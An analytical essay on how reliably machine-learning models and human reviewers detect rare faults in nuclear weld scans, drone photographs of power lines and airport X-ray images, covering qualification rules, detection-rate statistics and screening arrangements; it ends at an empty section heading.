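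The five additional false calls are unlikely to explain the detection of twelve more flaws. A stronger reason for caution is that some of the physical flaws had also been used to develop the model. The researchers expected this to have little effect because the new scans came from a different set-up and looked quite different.

The inspectors' misses are the most useful result. Many of the flaws showed up at only a few unusual beam angles. One of the researchers took the test before its release and found only 23 of the 62 flaws then in it, but recognised each missed crack as a clear indication once it was pointed out. The model analysed every angle equally thoroughly. This is a good reason to expect models to help with large data sets, even if they are no better than people at recognising cracks.

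The detection rate did not clearly rise with flaw size, at least within the small range tested. This is a problem for the standard method, because a90 is useful only if larger flaws are easier to find.

### Tests for the US nuclear regulator

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has since tested a commercial model from Trueflaw for the NRC. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) scanned the laboratory's mock-ups of welds between different metals. Most of the mock-ups had thermal fatigue cracks, which form when metal repeatedly heats and cools. An inspector with the highest level of certification compared each of the model's indications with the known flaws.

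The April 2025 version of the model found 37 of 40 flaws (92.5%), with 95% bounds of about 81% and 99%. Only 44% of the counted indications were real flaws, which implies about 47 false calls. The results exclude scans of cast stainless steel, for which there was no applicable procedure, so they don't show how the model would perform on that material.

Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* also reports that, later in 2025, a newer version found every flaw but made more false calls. The new model may be better, or it may be much the same model with a lower threshold. The laboratory could find out by raising the new model's threshold until it makes as many false calls as the old one, then counting the flaws it still finds. Either way, the newer version is probably preferable for screening, because an analyst can dismiss false calls but won't see the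 flaws the system misses.

Elen and colleagues also report a more worrying kind of failure in experiments with research models. One model was trained on a steel plate with four saw cuts, which are cheap to make and easy to measure. On a pipe section with three fatigue cracks and no saw cuts, it missed the flaw in all 128 images that showed one. It raised no false alarms on the other 352 images, so its accuracy was still 73%. On another pipe section, a model with the same training detected flaws in 262 of the 270 images that showed them, with no false alarms. That section contained four saw cuts as well as three cracks, which probably made it easier. But with only eight misses, the model must have detected some of the cracks too, unless very few of the images showed cracks.

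The researchers improved performance by shifting the training images sideways, changing their brightness and adding noise. They compared detection and false-alarm rates across all thresholds using the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. It ranged from about 0.6 to 0.98 before these changes and from 0.97 to 0.999 afterwards. In another test, a model found 268 of 269 flaw images but also flagged 183 of 327 harmless ones, so an analyst would still have to examine more than half of the sound metal.

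### Ringhals and the first use as a screen

EPRI first tried its reactor-lid model with American utilities, including Constellation Energy and the Tennessee Valley Authority, separately from their formal inspections. To shorten its reactor shutdowns, Vattenfall, which runs Ringhals, then decided to let the model screen all the data before analysts saw any. An EPRI manager told EPRI Journal that this had seemed "kind of an aggressive first step".

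Sweden's qualification body used mock-ups that EPRI shipped from the United States. In the blind part of the test, the model had to flag every flaw before the analysts could begin their part. It did, and every analyst who used it in the test passed. The analysts could look at all the data, not just the flagged areas.

During the first of two inspections at Ringhals, analysts checked everything by hand because they did not trust the model. Within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and in the second inspection the plant relied on it from the start. EPRI, which helped build the model, reports that the work took less time.

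The blind test is much better evidence than those few days. Cracks are so rare that a lid may contain none, which leaves a model nothing to miss. Even if the lids had contained two cracks, a model that finds only half of all cracks would have had a one in four chance of finding both. Checking all the data by hand was sensible and could have exposed a very bad model, but agreement over a few days cannot show that a model detects 99% of cracks rather than 90%. EPRI Journal also doesn't report how many flaws the blind test included, so it is unclear how much a perfect score proves.

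### How ENIQ would qualify a model

ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) combines evidence from practical trials and a technical justification. In the trials, inspectors examine test pieces with known flaws. In an open trial they are told about the flaws and must explain their results in detail, while in a blind trial they are not told. The technical justification is a written argument, based on physics, computer models, laboratory work and experience from plants, that the inspection will also find flaws that were not in the trials.

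The written case is necessary because nobody can afford enough test flaws to show by statistics alone whether an inspection is reliable. Trials usually concentrate on the "worst case" flaws, which physics predicts will be hardest to find, on the reasoning that inspectors who find those should also find the easier ones. *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007) explains that the outcome is generally a statement of whether there is high confidence in the inspection.

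The worst-case argument is weaker for a learned model. A physicist can explain why a tilted crack returns a faint echo, but often can't say why a network with millions of adjustable numbers responds to one echo but not another. ENIQ therefore expects the case for a model to rely more on experiments. It asks developers to describe the training data, show that it is free of harmful bias, and keep separate data for the final test. It also suggests treating flaw types that were rare in the training data as additional worst cases. This is a good rule, but trial designers can apply it only to flaw types they have thought of.

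ENIQ recommends replacing the separate open and blind trials with a single blind trial, so that developers cannot adapt the model to the test. To pass, the model might have to find every flaw at or above the target size. The trial can also include smaller flaws, which the model can miss without failing, to show how much margin it has.

Once qualified, the model must stay frozen, meaning it stops learning and always gives the same output for the same data. Otherwise the plant would soon be using a different model from the one that passed. A second copy may keep learning from new inspections, but the plant may not use its results until a later version passes qualification. A guide from the standards body ASTM (2021) likewise covers only systems whose software and settings stay fixed after qualification.

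Under ENIQ's methodology, a certificate for equipment or a procedure can remain valid indefinitely unless the equipment, the procedure or a mandatory code changes. The plant must submit every technical change to the qualification body, which decides whether more tests are necessary. Certificates for people should normally expire. This difference is reasonable for a frozen model, which does not get out of practice, but the data can still change, for example if the plant applies the model to welds with a coarser grain than those in the mock-ups. ENIQ limits each qualification to stated ranges for such conditions and requires a review if experience at the plant contradicts the test results. When a model screens the data, however, the plant will learn of few of its misses unless somebody also examines the data it cleared.

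ENIQ proposes using the false-alarm rate as an early warning. Nearly all the data are harmless, so a model given unfamiliar data has many more opportunities to raise a false alarm than to miss a crack, and operators should notice the false alarms first. This will often work, and monitoring the rate takes almost no effort. But the model trained on saw cuts missed all 128 images with flaws and raised no false alarms. A model that raises no false alarms may be working well or may have stopped detecting anything, and operators can't tell which from the false-alarm rate alone.

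### The crack nobody has seen

The most serious objection to virtual flaws is that they are altered copies of cracks engineers already have, so even 20,000 images made from three cracks contain no other kind of crack. An image made by weakening the echo of an 8.6 mm crack shows a faint large crack, which may differ from a real small one. Virkkunen and colleagues assumed in 2019 that the strength of the echo mattered most for detection, but in the later round robin, strength explained the inspectors' misses no better than size did. Cracks that grow in service may also branch or follow the grain of the metal in ways that laboratory cracks do not.

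Fully simulated flaws raise the same concern. The round robin included two, and all five inspectors found both, even the one who found only 16 of the 65 flaws. Virkkunen and colleagues concluded that simulated flaws seem significantly easier to find than real ones. A model trained or tested on such flaws could therefore get a misleadingly high score.

Supporters can reply that a virtual flaw begins as a recording of a physical crack, which makes it more realistic than a drawing or a saw cut. The same crack can also be placed in many different backgrounds, which is what mock-ups lack most. Human inspectors also train on notches and manufactured cracks, so they have the same problem with unfamiliar cracks. Models also generalise to some extent. Koskinen, Virkkunen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Different Flaw Data to Machine Learning Powered Ultrasonic Inspection*, found that a network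 performed well on flaws larger than those in its training data, although its performance on other types depended on which artificial flaws it had learned from.

The reply is convincing for a familiar kind of crack in an unfamiliar place, but much less so for an unfamiliar kind of crack. The comparison with people is also limited, because an analyst who sees a strange echo can ask what caused it without having seen one like it, whereas a model trained only to separate known flaws from sound metal may score the echo as harmless.

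Better simulation could narrow the gap. Xia and colleagues point out that a computer can produce hundreds of irregular flaws that would be too expensive to make in steel, and can copy the shape of a real flaw from a three-dimensional scan. Their examples use X-rays rather than ultrasound, and each simulator needs checking against physical measurements. Developers would also help by withholding one whole type of crack from training, testing the model on it, and reporting how many physical cracks, as well as how many images, they used.

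Operators could also add an anomaly detector, like the one considered for the track circuits at Adamuz, trained on scans of flawless metal. ENIQ mentions such models as a way to find suspicious signals without examples of flaws. They might still miss a faint crack, and they would flag many harmless oddities. But if the first model flags only 3% of the data and the second flags another 3%, analysts could still skip the other 94%.

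## Image models that review drone photographs of power lines

Drone inspections in California's fire-prone districts find something to repair on about one pole in four, whereas a reactor lid may have no cracks. An image model for power lines therefore has many examples of common damage to learn from, but it can still miss rare types, some of which can start a wildfire.

San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) has documented its programme in unusual detail because it wants customers to cover the cost. Kaminsky (2026), in *Errata Supplemental Testimony of Jennifer Kaminsky*, tells the state's utilities commission how the programme works and what it cost. Kaminsky manages the programme, and the account is favourable to it.

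### Two million photographs in San Diego

From 2019 to 2023, SDG&E made 101,602 drone inspections in areas with high wildfire risk, where it has about 90,000 poles. Pilots at first took about 40 photographs of each pole and later about 20. By early 2023, the company had used image models to check more than two million photographs for 20 types of damage. The inspections commonly find damaged insulators, exposed connections, loose hardware and damaged crossarms, the horizontal beams that support the wires.

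SDG&E now has more than 90 models, and some of them identify equipment instead of damage. These equipment models found about 2,500 porcelain surge arresters, which can give off sparks or molten material when they fail, and engineers used the results to speed up their replacement.

A qualified electrical worker still inspects every pole in the drone programme, either on site or from the photographs. The models then search the photographs for damage the worker missed. By the end of 2022, SDG&E had used the models to check more than 65,000 inspections. Staff also confirm damage in the field before repairing it, according to *Supplemental Rebuttal Testimony of Jennifer Kaminsky* (2026). The models' role is advisory, since damage the worker found still counts if a model misses it.

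Kaminsky says the models are over 85% accurate. Like ComEd's 86%, this figure does not show how much damage the models miss, because it does not measure the share of damage they detect.

Kaminsky (2026), in *Errata Supplemental Workpapers of Jennifer Kaminsky*, explains that SDG&E trained the models on damage labelled by the inspectors whose work they check. This works well when inspectors miss damage through inattention. If they overlook one broken insulator in ten, the model can still learn what a broken insulator looks like from the other nine, and it can find the tenth. But if inspectors never notice a certain type of hairline crack, every photograph of it goes into the training data labelled as undamaged.

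Ground inspections provide a partial check that does not depend on the models. After the drone inspections in the highest-risk district, ground inspectors found 62% fewer problems there in 2021 even though they inspected 20% more poles, a drop of about 68% per inspection. The drone inspections had not missed all of the remaining problems, because some damage was probably new and the drone inspections covered only fire and safety hazards. The result is also weak evidence about the models, because SDG&E did not begin using them as a check until 2021, after people had already inspected that district.

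### When the model helps choose the poles

In 2023 SDG&E stopped photographing every pole in these areas and began selecting about 13,500 of them a year, or 15%. It ranks the poles by a risk score that combines the likely consequences of a fire, the equipment's age and material, local wind and soil, and damage the models detected in earlier photographs. Slight wear on a crossarm may not need repair yet, but it raises the pole's score and makes another drone visit more likely.

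If the model overlooks the worn crossarm, the pole also gets a lower score and may wait longer for its next close inspection. At 15% a year, photographing every pole once would take almost seven years, and a pole that always scores low may never be selected. Workers still patrol all the lines from the ground each year, but SDG&E's main argument for drones is that damage at the top of a pole is often hard to see from the ground. Those patrols are therefore a weak safeguard against this kind of miss.

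Drone inspections cost an average of $662 per pole, against $18 for a conventional detailed inspection, which creates pressure to select fewer poles. SDG&E later asked to cut the number of drone inspections from 13,500 to 6,500 a year. In 2025 the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, the state's wildfire regulator for utilities, refused. It noted that drone inspections found problems much more often than detailed inspections, and said the reduction would probably leave risks unidentified.

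SDG&E also plans to use its models on photographs taken outside inspections, so workers need to review only some of them. A conference summary, DISTRIBUTECH's *Evolution of Compliance Risk Assessment*, gives photographs uploaded by field technicians as an example and says the company's image platform significantly reduces manual review. This would be screening, but it could still improve safety if nobody would otherwise look at the photographs. An expert for a community group opposing the costs suspects SDG&E eventually wants to replace its field inspectors. Kaminsky denies this and says qualified workers will continue to decide what needs action.

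### What PG&E found by looking again

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility whose line started the Camp Fire, has a much larger drone programme but has moved more slowly with image models. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) counts 266,810 aerial inspections in high-risk districts in 2025. People review the photographs, but PG&E has tested about 230 models from 14 vendors and is considering using models to rank images for review. This would change only how soon people find a fault if they eventually look at every image, but if they run out of time, the lowest-ranked images will go unreviewed. Energy Safety (2026), the wildfire regulator, has since approved a three-year plan in which PG&E will also use machine learning to assess the health of its equipment.

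A smaller PG&E project provides rare data on what ordinary drone inspections miss. In 2025 the company photographed the wires of seven transmission lines at intervals of roughly 50 feet, closely enough to show individual strands. Across 1,550 spans, the stretches between one support and the next, inspectors recorded 85 problems that earlier inspections had not identified. Seven were in the most urgent category, and six of those were in the middle of a span. The inspectors also counted 2,044 splices, where two lengths of wire join. Regular drone inspections of the same spans had identified 774, at most 38% of the splices present.

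People made these misses, and some of the damage may have been new, but an image model would have had the same difficulty wherever the photographs did not show the wire clearly. Fixing that requires different photographs rather than better training. PG&E plans to pilot extra span inspections from 2026 to 2028, midway through its normal three-year cycle, with fewer photographs aimed at the most dangerous conditions.

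PG&E and the engineering firm Exponent have also studied misses directly. Thurston, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Analytics for Asset Management*, compare drone and traditional inspections by analysing how long equipment survives after each. If parts cleared by one method fail sooner than similar parts cleared by the other, the first method is probably missing more faults. This approach doesn't need a complete list of the faults, but it does need years of failure data, and the comparison is fair only if both methods inspected similar equipment.

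PG&E already uses an image model called Waldo to find connectors, the parts that join wires. Three of the 14 or more connector types caused 65% of connector-related ignitions from 2021 to 2024, but PG&E's records do not show where each type is. PG&E has used Waldo to check about 300,000 poles and has found one of those three types at about 160,000 locations. It may use the results to decide where to clear vegetation around poles.

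In tests, Waldo's precision for the three types was between 79% and 94%. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, so it measures false alarms but not misses. If 90% of the 160,000 reports are correct, Waldo has found 144,000 real locations. That precision is compatible with a detection rate of 90%, which would mean Waldo missed 16,000 other locations, or a rate of 60%, which would mean it missed 96,000.

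### Why rare faults barely affect training

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its total loss over all the training images. The loss for one image is usually −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so the loss is high when p is low. A label with many images therefore has a large influence on training, even if the model already classifies those images well.

One remedy is to multiply the loss on rare classes by a larger weight, α. Another is the focal loss, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2017 and which also reduces the influence of easy images:

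Loss = −α (1 − p)^γ log(p)

If γ is 0, this is the ordinary weighted loss. If γ is 2, an image keeps only 0.25% of its ordinary loss when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and 81% when the model gives it 0.10. The following invented example uses 100,000 training images and sets α to 1.

| Type of image | Number | Probability of the correct label | Share of ordinary loss | Share of focal loss |
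|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound equipment | 99,000 | 0.95 | 95.0% | 21.6% |
| Common damage | 980 | 0.80 | 4.1% | 14.9% |
| Rare damage | 20 | 0.10 | 0.9% | 63.5% |

With the ordinary loss, the model could miss almost all of the rare damage and still score well. The focal loss gives those 20 images the most influence on training.

However, the focal loss can't make the images of damage more varied. If the 20 images show only three damaged poles, the model may memorise those poles. The focal loss also gives mislabelled images more influence. Suppose an inspector missed a crack and labelled the photograph "sound", but the model correctly gives damage a probability of 0.9. This produces a high loss, because the model gives the label "sound" a probability of only 0.1. The focal loss then pushes the model to stop recognising the crack. This is a serious drawback for a programme that trains on inspectors'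 labels to find what inspectors missed, so somebody should recheck the images with the highest loss before training on them.

### A 97% detection rate that hides a 20% one

A broad category can also hide a model's failure to detect a rare form of damage. In SDG&E's list of common problems, one category covers damaged arresters, insulators, armour rods and "other pole top work". The model that IBM Research built for Norway's railways separates sleeper cracks into long ones, short ones and those close to a fastening, but has a single class called "rail defect". A good score for a broad class does not show that the model finds every type of damage in it. Broad classes are still often sensible, because narrower ones might have too few examples.

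Suppose a test contains 1,000 damaged metal fittings. Of these, 980 have common faults such as rust or loose bolts, and 20 are badly worn hooks like the one that failed before the Camp Fire. The model finds 966 of the common faults and 4 of the hooks.

| Damage | In the test | Found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common faults | 980 | 966 | 98.6% |
| Worn hooks | 20 | 4 | 20.0% |
| All damaged fittings | 1,000 | 970 | 97.0% |

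The model misses 14 common faults and 16 hooks. If a missed common fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire and a missed hook has a 1 in 100 chance, the missed hooks account for 99% of the expected fires from missed damage.

The average can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. One new version might find 976 common faults and 4 hooks, for an overall rate of 98.0%. Another might find 960 common faults and 14 hooks, for 97.4%. The first would look better, although it would miss 16 hooks and the second would miss only 6.

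Reporting a separate detection rate for each dangerous subtype solves this problem if the test has enough examples of each. A smaller test with 100 damaged fittings would contain about two worn hooks, far too few to measure a rate. A utility would have to collect examples of worn hooks specifically for the test, and someone would first have to realise that they need a separate rate.

### New cameras, new equipment and new rules

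A model that tests well can make more errors when the photographs change. Vivalda and colleagues report that older image-processing methods often did well on test data but generalised poorly and needed continual tuning. Learned models are usually more robust, but they also have trouble with conditions absent from their training data, such as snow on a crossarm, low winter sun or an unfamiliar type of connector.

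In 2021, to reduce costs, SDG&E replaced its drone shots from below the wires with a picture taken from the ground. With the same lens, a crack that is eight pixels wide from 5 metres is about two pixels wide from 20 metres. A model trained on the earlier photographs could easily miss the crack at that size. A new version of a model should therefore be tested on photographs taken the way the utility takes them now, with separate results for each camera position.

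SDG&E has also shared its models' predictions on other utilities' photographs so that PG&E and Southern California Edison could judge how well the models work on their equipment. This is a good test of distribution shift, provided the utilities count the damage the models missed, because checking only flagged damage would again measure precision.

The correct labels can also change when a utility revises its inspection rules. PG&E's 2025 inspection guide allowed up to three feet of slack in the cables that brace a pole, while the 2026 guide allows two inches. A shipping lock left on a working transformer disables a device that responds to internal faults. Inspectors did not have to report such a lock in 2025, but in 2026 it requires an expedited repair. A model trained on the 2025 records would have learned that both conditions were harmless. Adding new photographs would not fully correct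 this. PG&E would also have to relabel or remove the old photographs whose labels are now wrong.

Such changes also make inspection statistics misleading. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of aerial inspections that reported a broken fuse at priority B, the third most urgent level, fell from 0.76% to 0.09%. PG&E attributes the fall mainly to a decision to give a common fuse condition a lower priority. Someone watching only the number of alarms could not tell whether a fall like this came from a rule change, a failing model or better equipment.

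### A fault with no category

Many classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels. The network first calculates a raw score z for each label, then usually converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The sum runs over all the labels, so the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a model knows only "sound", "cracked crossarm" and "broken insulator", and a photograph of an unfamiliar fault gets raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The formula gives "sound" a probability of 73%. Scores of 12.0, 10.5 and 10.1 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between the scores matter. It is therefore impossible to tell from the 73% alone whether the photograph strongly resembled sound equipment or only resembled the two known faults even less.

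Using a separate model for each kind of damage avoids this choice. But if no model covers the fault, the photograph is still cleared.

People can make a similar mistake. In September 2023, a bird touched a PG&E transmission line and electrified a steel pole and the metal fence touching it, which started a two-acre fire. Inspectors had recorded three places on the line where a fence was too close, but missed that one of these fences was touching the pole. PG&E's documents did not list such contact as a fire risk. The company later reviewed its open records and found 43 cases of metal touching steel structures. A model trained on the earlier records would probably have learned to report nearby fences without treating contact as more urgent.

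Inspection results can change a great deal with the number of conditions inspectors are told to record. When SDG&E told its drone inspectors in 2023 to record every condition that a detailed inspection covers, instead of only fire and safety hazards, the share of inspections that found a problem rose from an average of 25% to 64%. Many of the additional problems were minor, such as damaged signs, but inspectors had presumably been leaving similar ones unrecorded before the change.

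### Methods for finding unfamiliar faults

An anomaly detector doesn't need a list of faults. A common design divides photographs of normal equipment into small patches and uses a pretrained network to turn each patch into a list of numbers, which it stores. It does the same with a new photograph, compares each patch's numbers with the stored ones, and raises an alarm if even the closest match is too different. In principle, this could detect a worn hook or a fence touching a pole without earlier photographs of either.

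Such detectors do very well on older factory benchmarks but less well on harder ones. MVTec AD 2, which the German machine-vision company MVTec released in 2025, has more than 8,000 images, some with tiny defects, transparent objects or changed lighting. In the initial evaluation, the leading methods averaged below 60% on a measure of how well they mark the defective areas. Factory photographs are also easier to inspect than photographs of power lines, because they show the same product in the same position every time. Power poles differ in age, equipment and background, and a bird's nest or a new brand of insulator may look more unusual than a dangerous crack.

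False alarms would be a major problem. At 20 photographs per structure, PG&E's 266,810 aerial inspections would produce about 5.3 million images. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have to review about 53,000 false alarms, roughly 80% as many as the 66,133 conditions that inspectors reported. Choosing normal photographs for training is also difficult. Inspectors reported problems on about a quarter of the structures, so a random collection would teach the detector that many kinds of damage are normal.

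An out-of-distribution score instead estimates whether an image resembles the training data. One version, the energy score, uses the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula. In the example above, that value is 2.3 for the low raw scores and 12.3 for the high ones, although the probabilities are identical. An operator could have a person review images with unusually low values, even when the model classifies the equipment as sound.

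Scoring how unfamiliar each photograph is would probably work better for detecting unfamiliar scenes than unfamiliar faults. If an ordinary pole has one strange crack, most of the photograph is still familiar, so its overall score may be normal. A new camera, however, could make every photograph seem unfamiliar. The scores would then be a useful warning that the model needs retesting, but a poor way to decide which poles need a closer look. Scoring small parts of each image separately would help detect the crack, but would also cause more false alarms.

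Developers can also create synthetic defects by editing damage into photographs of undamaged equipment, much as they add virtual flaws to ultrasonic scans. In both cases, a model may learn to recognise traces of the editing or an unrealistic version of the damage. A utility could get more realistic examples by mounting discarded, damaged hardware on a training pole and photographing it with its usual drones. It should keep some examples of real damage out of training and test the model on them.

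### Vision-language models and what they leave out

A general vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces ordinary language. It doesn't need a fixed list of labels, so an operator can ask it to describe anything wrong with a pole. Its broad training may also help it recognise a situation that no utility has labelled, such as a fence touching a steel structure.

Early results on inspection images were mediocre. MMAD, a 2025 benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions about more than 8,000 industrial images. The best model in its initial evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 74.9%. Models have improved greatly since then, so this score is a poor guide to what the best ones could do in late 2026. The images also show manufactured products, not power lines photographed from a drone.

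The multiple-choice format is a more lasting limitation. A question such as "Is the insulator cracked?" identifies both the part to examine and the fault to look for. A model could answer it correctly and still not mention the crack when asked to summarise 20 photographs of a pole. Someone reading the summary can check a reported crack against the photograph, but has no reason to look for an unreported one.

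A utility could measure these omissions by giving the model complete sets of photographs of poles with known damage and counting how many of the problems each summary mentions. It should count urgent problems separately, because a summary that lists nine rusty bolts but omits a cracked hook still has a 90% detection rate. It would also need to penalize false alarms, because otherwise a model could score well by mentioning every conceivable fault.

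Asking the model about each component in turn would probably reduce omissions. PG&E is developing a checklist of detailed questions for the people who review its span photographs, and the model could be given the same questions. "Not visible" should be an allowed answer, so that a missing view leads to another photograph instead of a guess that the part is sound. The checklist should end with an open question about anything else unusual, since in 2023 PG&E's list of fire risks would not have included the fence.

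## Airport X-ray screening and the person behind the filter

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons, and almost none of the bags contain one. Psychologists have tested screeners for years, with and without automatic detectors, so there is better evidence from airports than from railways or power grids on how well a person catches what a machine misses. The results matter for infrastructure inspection because people who review track images or ultrasonic scans are also looking for something that is nearly always absent.

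### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people a search task that resembled X-ray baggage screening and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss more targets when they are rare the prevalence effect.

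Part of the explanation is that people stop searching sooner. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking studies that found searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rarer. People also want more evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory, the usual framework for such experiments, calls the amount of evidence a person requires the criterion. It separates the criterion from sensitivity, which here means how well a person can tell targets from harmless objects, not the detection rate.

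An invented example shows how much a screener's criterion for reporting a bag matters. Suppose the screener's impression of how dangerous each image looks can be scored, with an average of 0 for harmless bags and 3 for bags with a weapon. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A screener who reports every bag above 1.5 misses 7% of the weapons and raises false alarms on 7% of the harmless bags. If the criterion rises to 2.5, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 0.6%, even though the screener can distinguish weapons from harmless objects as well as before.

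*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion at low prevalence, but no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift may be overestimated because small studies tended to report the most extreme results, a possible sign of publication bias.

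The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Inspectors of tracks or power lines rarely get immediate feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them.

Wolfe and other researchers later tested newly trained US airport screeners on five sets of X-rays, as Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at detecting threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. They also received feedback during the fourth set, so the more frequent threats may not fully explain the improvement.

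Tiredness does not seem to be the main reason screeners miss rare threats. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners worked through a simulated hour of cabin bags, some with a break after every 20 minutes and some without. Performance did not decline in either group, but how readily screeners flagged a bag still changed with how common threats were.

The rarity of a particular kind of target may also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may simply have been harder to see. The result is still worrying for edge cases because a fault too rare to train a model well may also be one the reviewer has stopped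 looking for.

### Attempts to reduce the effect

Telling people to be careful is unlikely to be enough. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that worked was placing bursts of frequent targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. False alarms also rose, as one would expect if people had become more willing to report a target without getting better at seeing one.

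A simpler remedy is to let people correct their last answer, since someone who presses "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row may press it again before noticing that an image is different. In one experiment, this eliminated the prevalence effect. But *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* notes that later experiments found only a marginal benefit when the search was difficult. An undo button is easy to add and probably worth having, but it can't help with a crack that the reviewer never saw.

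### Planted guns and bombs

Many airports use a method during real work that is similar to the bursts of frequent targets. In threat image projection (TIP), the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. When the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it added one. The screener then examines the bag again without the added item or, if nothing was added, staff inspect the bag further.

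Airports can measure a screener's detection rate during routine work by counting the share of planted items the screener finds, which few of the other industries can do. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport between 2015 and 2019, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The airport planted items in about 2.9% of images.

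A screener's score is only meaningful after many planted images, because some images are much harder to detect than others. In the first half-year, the airport needed 93 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. By the last half-year it needed 189, because average scores had risen so high that screeners differed little from one another. Screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise the planted images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

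To find out whether TIP scores predict real performance, researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score was associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. TIP can therefore help an airport tell its stronger screeners from its weaker ones. It is less suitable for estimating how many weapons get through, because screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than they found of the planted ones.

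The 79% depends on how difficult the airport made its tests. Buser and colleagues' statistical model implies that an average screener at one type of checkpoint, using one type of machine, would find a gun about 82% of the time in the easiest tests and about 35% in the hardest. An airport could raise its average just by running more easy tests.

Planted items can be easier to spot than real ones because the editing leaves visible traces. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Planted items can also be harder to spot, because the software positions them at random and may put a knife behind a dense object or at an angle that hides its shape, as a real smuggler would do on purpose. Airports can reduce these problems by storing images of whole packed bags and removing those that look fake or are too easy or too hard.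 With stored images, they can also show screeners bags known to be harmless and count the false alarms.

TIP should also make screeners more attentive, because it raises the prevalence of apparent threats from almost zero to about 3%. But people in the 2005 experiment still missed 16% of targets at 10% prevalence and 30% at 1%, so much of the effect probably remains at 3%. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who get used to planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing. They recommend continuing covert tests, which remind staff that a threat can be real.

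In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A second reader may therefore be at least as good a use of staff time. However, Wolfe's experiments found no benefit when two people searched together, possibly because they influenced each other's decisions.

### Marking a bag, searching it or clearing it

Automatic explosives detectors are standard for hold baggage and increasingly common for cabin baggage. CASRA, a Swiss research centre for aviation security, explains that these detectors identify explosives by their material, whereas newer systems recognise guns and knives by shape. Good explosives detectors for cabin bags find 75–90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6–20% of bags.

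An airport can use such a detector in several ways.

| Arrangement | If the detector raises an alarm | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen alarm resolution | a screener examines the marked area and decides | a screener examines the image |
| Automated decision | the bag goes straight to further inspection | a screener examines the image |
| Alarm-only screening | a screener or a search team checks the bag | nobody views the image |

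"Automated decision" is less risky than it sounds, because screeners can no longer dismiss an alarm and they still review the other bags as before. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* that airports should consider it in place of on-screen resolution. The drawback is that false alarms on 6–20% of harmless bags would require staff to inspect 600 to 2,000 of every 10,000.

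Alarm-only screening saves work because staff view only the bags that the software flags, and European airports can now buy approved systems for it. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, tests security equipment against common standards. In July, ECAC (2026) listed products from two developers for detecting prohibited items such as weapons, both at Standard 1. It had added SeeTrue's software in January and Smiths Detection's in April. Smiths Detection (2026) announced that certification "clears the way for alarm-only screening", and Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, describes the system as AI-based.

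Each approval covers a particular scanner, algorithm version and even type of tray, a sensible precaution similar to the rule that a qualified model for nuclear inspection must stay frozen. But ECAC's public list contains no detection or false-alarm rates, so passengers and outside researchers cannot tell from it how many knives an approved system may miss. The Netherlands also certifies such software itself, and Passenger Terminal Today reports that its test includes national detection requirements beyond Standard 1. SeeTrue obtained the Dutch certificate in April 2025 (SeeTrue, 2026).

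These approvals followed testing, and results at a working checkpoint could differ. Published results from live trials of automatic clearing are hard to find. Covert tests would be especially valuable in such a trial, because TIP results could be misleading. If the software adds the gun image after the detector has analysed the scan, it tests only the screener, and only on bags the screener sees. To test the whole system, the airport would have to add the gun image before the detector analyses the scan, and count a miss whenever the detector clears a bag with a gun image in it.

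### A red frame in the wrong place

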